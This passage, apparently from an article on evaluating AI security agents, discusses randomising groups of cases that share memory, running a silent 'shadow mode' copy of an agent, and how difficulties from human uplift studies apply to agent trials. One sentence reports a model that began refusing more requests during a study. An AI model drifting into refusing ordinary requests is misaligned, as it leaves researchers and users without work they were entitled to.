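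A better remedy is to randomise whole groups of cases that share a memory. For example, each of a company's offices could have its own memory store, and all of an office's cases in a given week could be run under the same condition, with or without alerts. The operator must then treat each group as a family when calculating intervals, and clear or swap an office's store if the office later changes condition.

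The order in which the arms run also has to be random. *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference* (2026) describes eight comparisons in which the arm with memory always ran first, while the servers slowed by a factor of about 3.5 over several days. The system gave up in 20 runs without memory and 1 with it, but nobody could tell whether the memory or the server slowdown caused the difference.

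### Running a silent blind copy

An operator who doesn't want to withhold alerts can run a copy of the live agent beside it. The live agent gets the alert and acts, while the copy gets the same case without the alert. The system logs the copy's conclusion but blocks its actions, a setup engineers call shadow mode. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends shadow mode for safety-critical networks before any trial in which a new system controls part of the traffic.

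Shadow mode tests the agent under live timing and on current cases. In an experiment in *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), silent copies of updated software components exposed problems that isolated tests had missed. Each repetition revealed an average of 8 more cases of unstable retries and 17 more of drift from the system's policies.

The copy works well only until the live agent changes something. Suppose the live agent reads the alert and locks the backup account after five minutes. The copy, still searching, finds the account locked and may conclude "stolen credentials" because the lock suggests that the live agent did. The lock may also have stopped the thief from copying more files, so the copy never sees the evidence that further copying would have left.

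A snapshot taken when the alert arrives keeps the lock out of the copy's evidence, but like a frozen case, it also leaves out everything else that happens later. The operator can instead let both agents read live data and accept the copy's conclusion only if it comes before the live agent's first action. This would exclude many of the cases where the alert led to a quick response, and the alert may have mattered most in those cases. The operator should count the excluded cases and use the snapshot for them.

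Even a perfectly isolated copy cannot show what would have happened if the company had followed its advice. It also cannot question the account's owner without revealing itself, or test a theory by restarting the backup job. If the blind agent would have left the account open, only a trial that withholds alerts can show how often that leads to further theft.

An operator can combine the two methods by randomly choosing, for each case, whether the assisted or the blind agent acts while the other runs silently. The operator then has both conclusions for every case, and can check whether the blind agent reaches the same conclusions when it acts as when it runs silently. If it does not, the silent results need the same caution as those from frozen cases.

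### What carries over from trials with people

Human uplift studies are experiments that test whether AI helps people perform a task. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run such studies, often to find out whether AI could help with dangerous work in biology or computer security. The experts described nine difficulties, some of which also affect blind and assisted runs of an agent. Others largely disappear because the operator can reset the agent.

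| Difficulty in human uplift studies | Does it affect runs of an agent? |
|---|---|
| The tasks cover only some of the ways to reach a goal | Yes, stored cases cover only some incidents |
| The right control condition is unclear | Yes, the blind agent should have whatever it would use if the assistance did not exist |
| The model changes during the study | Yes, if another company hosts it |
| Secrecy keeps important details out of reports | Yes |
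| Participants share information or use forbidden tools | Only through shared memory or live systems, since a reset removes the agent's own memory |
| Results soon go out of date | Partly, but the operator can rerun frozen cases |
| Participants know they have AI and expect it to help | Mostly no, since a blind agent need not know that an alert exists |
| The participants differ from the people of interest | No, if the operator tests the agent it will use |
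| Participants differ in their skill with AI and improve over time | No, since every run starts from the same point |

The third difficulty is that a model can change during a study, which can be hard to notice. One expert found that a supposedly unchanged model had begun to refuse more requests, and the researchers could no longer get the earlier version. If such a change affects both arms at once, as it does when blind and assisted runs alternate, the comparison is still fair, but it measures the average effect across two versions. The experts want providers to guarantee fixed versions for the length of a study.

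The greatest advantage of testing agents is that researchers can rerun the experiment. Another expert described reviewers who ask why a study did not try a different model. Trying one would mean recruiting a new group of participants if the study tested people, but only running the frozen cases again if it tested an agent.

The advantage does not extend to the staff who read the agent's conclusions. They remember earlier cases, talk to colleagues, and their trust in the agent changes as they see it succeed and fail. An operator who wants to know whether alerts to the agent improve the staff's decisions faces all nine difficulties again.
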